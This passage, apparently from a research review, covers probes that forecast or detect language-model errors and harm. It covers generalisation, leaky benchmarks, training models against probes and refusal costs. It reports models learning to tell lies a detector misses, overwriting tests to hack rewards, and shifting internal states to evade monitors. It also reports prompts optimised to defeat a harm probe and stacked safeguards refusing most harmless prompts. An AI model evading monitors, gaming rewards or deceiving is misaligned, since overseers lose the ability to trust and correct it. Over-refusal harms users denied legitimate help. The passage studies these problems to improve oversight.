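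Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, across all three datasets and all three models, but none on maths. A plausible reason is that models store different facts, while the difficulty of a calculation can be judged from the problem itself.

The 5% overstates what a gate would gain in normal use. On these questions, the model being predicted always fails when the other model succeeds, so a probe that relied on signs of the other model's success would predict wrongly. Normal use also includes questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and such signs help there.

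Once an answer exists, an observer can read it along with the question. Obeso and colleagues' detectors lost little accuracy on text from other models, and Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, report that an observer can do better than the model that wrote the text. They trained classifiers to find the first token of each false passage in Mistral 7B's answers. Some classifiers used Mistral's own hidden states, and others used those of SmolLM2, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, as it read the same answers.

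The best classifier on SmolLM2's states had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best one on Mistral's. A random score would get 0.005. But the test contained only 57 such tokens, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier from a single random starting point. Mistral's own states did better with the two simplest classifiers. It is therefore plausible that a small observer can compete with the model's own states, but the results are too uncertain to show that it is better.

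Overall, the evidence suggests that a model's hidden states carry a small amount of information unavailable to an observer when the model recalls facts, and little or none in other cases. The main reason to use them is therefore that they are already available, while an observer has to process every question or answer again.

### Choosing between solving and delegating

Forecasts can also be used to decide which model should handle a question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or delegate it to a stronger model. The forecast comes from the model's own output and directly determines whether the model delegates.

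They labelled each problem by sampling five solutions to it. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one solution was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that did not.

Such training can change the ability that the model is supposed to assess. When Yang and colleagues instead trained models to output just the correct label, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance on maths and 20% on science. The labels described the models as they were before training, so Yang and colleagues tested every trained model's problem-solving again and compared its decisions with the new results.

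The next table shows the results on maths for two sizes of Qwen3. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate".

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | Ability kept, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Probe on the question | 0.70 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Adapters trained on the labels | 0.73 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Label training mixed with maths problems | 0.63 | 0.75 | 100% |
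| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 0.85 | 103% |

Reinforcement learning beat the probe by 0.14 points at both sizes. The trained 4B model wrote about 150 tokens per question, including a short analysis before its decision, so unlike a probe, it could begin to work on the problem first. But the results were similar when Yang and colleagues had models give the decision first, which suggests the analysis is not the main source of the advantage.

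The maths labels are too lenient for a gate that has to prevent errors. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one of five solutions right (1 − 0.8⁵), so "solve" would usually be the correct decision even though a single answer would be wrong 80% of the time. A system that gives users one answer needs labels based on single attempts and a threshold that reflects the penalty for an error.

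The method worked well for dividing work between models. In the maths routing test, Qwen3 4B alone reached 69% accuracy, and the stronger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 86%. Letting the small model select which problems to delegate gave 80%, compared with 72% for delegating the same number at random.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions about whether to delegate reflected their own ability or just the general difficulty of the problems. They gave 722 programming problems to models that had learned to delegate only on maths or science, and measured how often each model, and an unrelated model called OLMoE, could solve each problem. The decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success rate after controlling for the model's own.

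The decisions therefore contain information that OLMoE's results do not. This is weaker than showing privileged access, because one unrelated model's results measure general difficulty imperfectly. The comparison also uses OLMoE's own successes, not the forecasts of an observer trained on the Qwen model's record. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such an observer could be a much stronger baseline.

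## What makes these gates fail?

A gate that does well in testing can still fail in use. Yax and colleagues' forecasts tracked accuracy less closely as questions got further from the training data, and probes that score finished answers have a similar weakness. Other gates fail because the benchmark was easier than it looked, or because training or an attacker has pushed the text towards whatever the probe scores as safe.

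### Unfamiliar questions

A probe learns whatever patterns separate right answers from wrong ones in its training set, and some of those patterns exist only there. If most errors in a trivia set concern sport, a probe can score well by detecting questions about sport. It will then flag correct answers about sport in another dataset.

Srey and colleagues measured how much less accurate probes become on unfamiliar data. Their seven datasets come in three formats: short answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice. They tested each probe on new questions from its training dataset, on other datasets in the same format, and on datasets in a different format. The table gives the AUROC. The first column of results averages five models and the other two cover only Qwen3 8B, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

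| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio compares attention to the prompt with attention to earlier tokens of the answer. It was among the best inputs on familiar formats but performed close to chance on unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that the ratio depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer, which change with the format.

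Internal variance lost almost nothing. It consists of two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, plus the average entropy of the token probabilities. A linear probe on these three numbers has only four adjustable parameters, compared with thousands for a probe on a full hidden state, so it has little room to learn the quirks of one dataset.

Using few inputs is not enough, however. A probe on entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.42 on unfamiliar formats, which is worse than guessing. A linear probe with a single input mainly learns whether high values go with right or wrong answers, and this can differ between datasets. Srey and colleagues found that probes on a single measure of layer differences sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders when trained on different datasets.

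The paper concludes that structured, compressed inputs transfer better than raw hidden states. Its table supports this for internal variance, but probes using the ten highest token probabilities did worse on unfamiliar formats than probes using the average hidden state. On Gemma 3 12B, the ranking of the inputs changed substantially. More flexible probes generally did worse than linear ones on unfamiliar data.

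In a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short benchmark answers and used them to score individual claims in long answers about people, films, cities and other subjects. The next table gives the AUROC averaged over eight sets of long answers.

| Estimator | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
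| Token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Here the probes had no advantage over token entropy, which needs no labels, although entropy misses errors that a model makes confidently.

Training a probe on long text helped mainly with text of the same kind. A hidden-state probe trained on 256 claims from Qwen3 8B's biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from that set, but 0.62 on the eight other sets. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the labelling model had reference documents only for the set used in training.

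Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, offer an explanation for such losses. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 16 datasets on the same layer of the same model. The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, and most probes did well on their own dataset but were close to chance on others. The clearest exception was three sets of maths word problems, where a probe trained on one set also worked on the other two. A model may therefore have several signals of uncertainty, each useful for certain kinds of question.

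The method may exaggerate how separate these signals are. With thousands of dimensions and limited data, two probes can point in very different directions even if they partly rely on the same signal. Cohen and colleagues also measured accuracy at each probe's own threshold, so a probe that still ranked the answers well on a new dataset but gave them all higher scores would appear to have failed.

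They suggest that further training can unify the signals, by teaching the model to follow instructions or by adding a special "I don't know" token to its vocabulary. Their accuracy figures give this limited support. Averaged over the 16 datasets, probe accuracy rose with instruction training from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B, but stayed at 0.72 for Qwen3 14B. With the special token, it fell from 0.69 to 0.67 for Mistral 7B.

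Labelled examples from the intended setting are a more dependable remedy. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 of them gave most of the accuracy available from larger sets. Developers also need to test on whole datasets held out of training, and to reset the threshold, which often does not transfer even when the ranking does. Long prompts need a separate test, since some of Google's probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks in long ones.

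### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Many benchmarks for error detection supply right and wrong answers, which researchers run through a model instead of letting it write its own. If the wrong answers are worded differently from the right ones, a detector can identify them without picking up any sign of the model's uncertainty.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) checked how much this matters by testing 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and six benchmarks, four of which put the answer text in the prompt. Their main control uses no language model and compares the wording of an answer with that of the reference answer, based on how often each word occurs. If a detector beats this control by less than 0.05 AUROC, they treat its score as a product of the benchmark.

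The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods. SAPLMA is a linear probe on one layer's hidden state at the last token. DRIFT, the paper's own method, is a linear probe on the differences between the hidden states of four upper layers. HaluEval and TruthfulQA supply the answers, while HaluBench and RAGTruth use answers that models wrote freely.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
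|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Wording alone separates HaluEval's supplied right and wrong answers almost perfectly. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the same questions, the DRIFT detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of that drop could be because the model's own errors are subtler than the supplied ones, but the 0.96 score is a poor guide to how the detector would perform in use.

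A high score for the control does not prove that a particular detector exploits wording, because the control uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector does not have. SAPLMA also scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so it evidently did not use the wording cue available in that dataset.

Supervised probes on upper layers held up best. Across twelve models, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, against 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. This supports the simple linear probe as a default, since DRIFT's more elaborate input made no difference on average. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as free of wording cues, yet the wording control scored 0.77 there in their own results. The probes therefore beat the control by much less than they beat chance.

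RAGTruth tests whether an answer is faithful to supplied documents. The paper concludes that no method did significantly better than chance on it, with every score between 0.43 and 0.57. But its detailed results include a score of 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary over ten sampled answers. If that figure is correct, the conclusion is too pessimistic. The comparison also left out the lookback ratio, which suits this task better than most of the methods tested because it measures attention to the supplied text.

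Researchers often check a probe by retraining it on shuffled labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this 30 times for their strongest results, and DRIFT's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 0.50, the level expected by chance. This check detects a probe that merely memorises its training examples, but not one that relies on wording cues, because shuffling also breaks the connection between the wording and the labels.

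Probes for harm can mislead in the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained one on an early layer and found that it separated two collections of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Much of what it detected was probably the style of a collection. If all the harmful examples come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, a test on the same two sources will not reveal the problem. Developers can guard against it by drawing both kinds of example from several sources, letting the model write its own answers, and reporting a text-only baseline alongside the probe's results.

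### Training a model against its own probe

A probe's score can become unreliable if it is used as a reward for reinforcement learning, which is appealing because the score takes little compute. Training favours any change that improves the score, including changes that don't improve the model's behaviour. The model may write text that the probe scores incorrectly, or its hidden states may shift so that the probe is no longer accurate.

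Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies to questions about facts given in the prompt. They trained a linear probe to detect the deceptive replies and used it to help label the data for further training. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. These scores imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector flags it.

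If the detector catches a share r of all lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r.

Telling the truth earns more than lying, on average, whenever r is above one-third. At r = 0.7, a lie earns −0.1 points on average. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO lied in more than 85% of their replies. They must have learned to tell the lies that the detector missed.

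Three changes kept the models honest:

- **A more sensitive detector.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's replies were deceptive in one test. More sensitivity means more false alarms. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 91% at 1%.
- **Less exploration.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of replies, so the model never tries out its own lies on the detector. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.
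- **A stronger pull towards the original model.** GRPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising this penalty brought deception close to zero.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems where it could earn the reward by overwriting the tests instead of solving the problem. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe or a language-model judge flagged cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the models trained with the probe finished slightly worse at programming than they had started.

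The models first produced cheating answers that the probe would have misjudged even from the original model's hidden states. The trained models' own hidden states shifted away from what the probe could detect only after cheating had become common.

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by flipping the true labels at random. Monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate suppressed cheating as well as, or better than, real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit, so the model can only respond to the average reward. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Because a real monitor's errors follow patterns, its accuracy before training doesn't reliably predict how well it will suppress cheating during training.

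Wong and colleagues got much better results with a probe trained on examples of the exact form of cheating, taken from three earlier runs without a monitor. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, none ended in cheating and the probe's readings stayed stable. In seven runs with different random seeds, the probe also suppressed cheating, but the hidden states shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. A model can therefore behave well after such training while the probe becomes less reliable as a gate.

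Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating, but the model also learned more evasion. Including easier problems helped because honest attempts then earned more reward. In two other settings, the misbehaviour was flattering patients by endorsing their mistaken diagnoses and padding biographies with invented facts. Better designs sometimes brought this misbehaviour back to its level before training.

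In contrast, the probe-based rewards that Prasad and colleagues used reduced false claims. Even without repairs inserted into its answers, the trained model made about 10% fewer false claims than the original. In a blind comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so they had not become noticeably worse in other ways. The reward probes also selected repairs as well from the trained model's hidden states as from the original's, so training had not noticeably damaged the probes.

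Prasad and colleagues' reward probes differed in reading a frozen copy of the original model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave computed the detector's scores before training began, and their models still learned to evade it. The rest of the reward probably matters more. In the experiments on lying and programming, misbehaviour earned extra points unless the detector caught it. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by ratings for clarity and relevance, so their reward did not favour false claims over true ones. Honest retractions were also fairly easy to learn.

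Longer training may undo a probe's initial success. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares using a reward from a frozen copy of the model with using the probe's gradient to adjust the model's weights directly. Direct training increased the size of the hidden states until many tokens fell outside the range that the loss covered, so a low loss no longer meant good behaviour. With the frozen copy, the size of Llama's hidden states stayed within 3% of the original. But after extended training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

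Another possible remedy is to refit the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with continuously updated ones, varies how many probes supply the reward, and tests both the model's behaviour and whether the unwanted property remains detectable. Meanwhile, the safest course is to keep the gate's probe out of the reward. Prasad and colleagues used separate probes to flag claims and to reward repairs, and Cundy and Gleave recommend an additional monitor not used in training.

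Attackers can also craft inputs that defeat a probe. A probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts optimised against it.

### The price of a working gate

Even a gate that works as intended withholds useful answers, and the loss is largest where the model is usually right. In Srey and colleagues' test on long answers about books, 663 of Qwen3 8B's 746 claims were correct, and the internal-variance probe distinguished right claims from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that blocks half of the 83 wrong claims also blocks about 200 right ones. Using this threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong claim does at least about five times as much harm as a right one does good.

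Adding safeguards increases refusals of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven around Vicuna 7B, an older open model, including two probes, a separate classifier and a filter for unlikely text. They set each of the four safeguards with adjustable thresholds to block 1% of general instructions. The complete system refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from the safeguards' separate refusal rates. Many of these prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, the result is a reason to measure refusals on the whole system instead of estimating them from each safeguard's rate.

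A low overall refusal rate can also hide a high one for specialists. Anthropic's probe for weapons-related requests flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did, and security researchers face the same problem with gates on cyberattacks. Suppose a gate refuses 0.05% of all traffic, every refusal is a mistake, and all of them fall on the 1% of requests that concern professional biology. Biologists then have 5% of their requests refused, which is about one a day for a biologist who sends 20 a day. Developers can detect this problem by measuring false positives separately for each profession or subject the gate is likely to affect.
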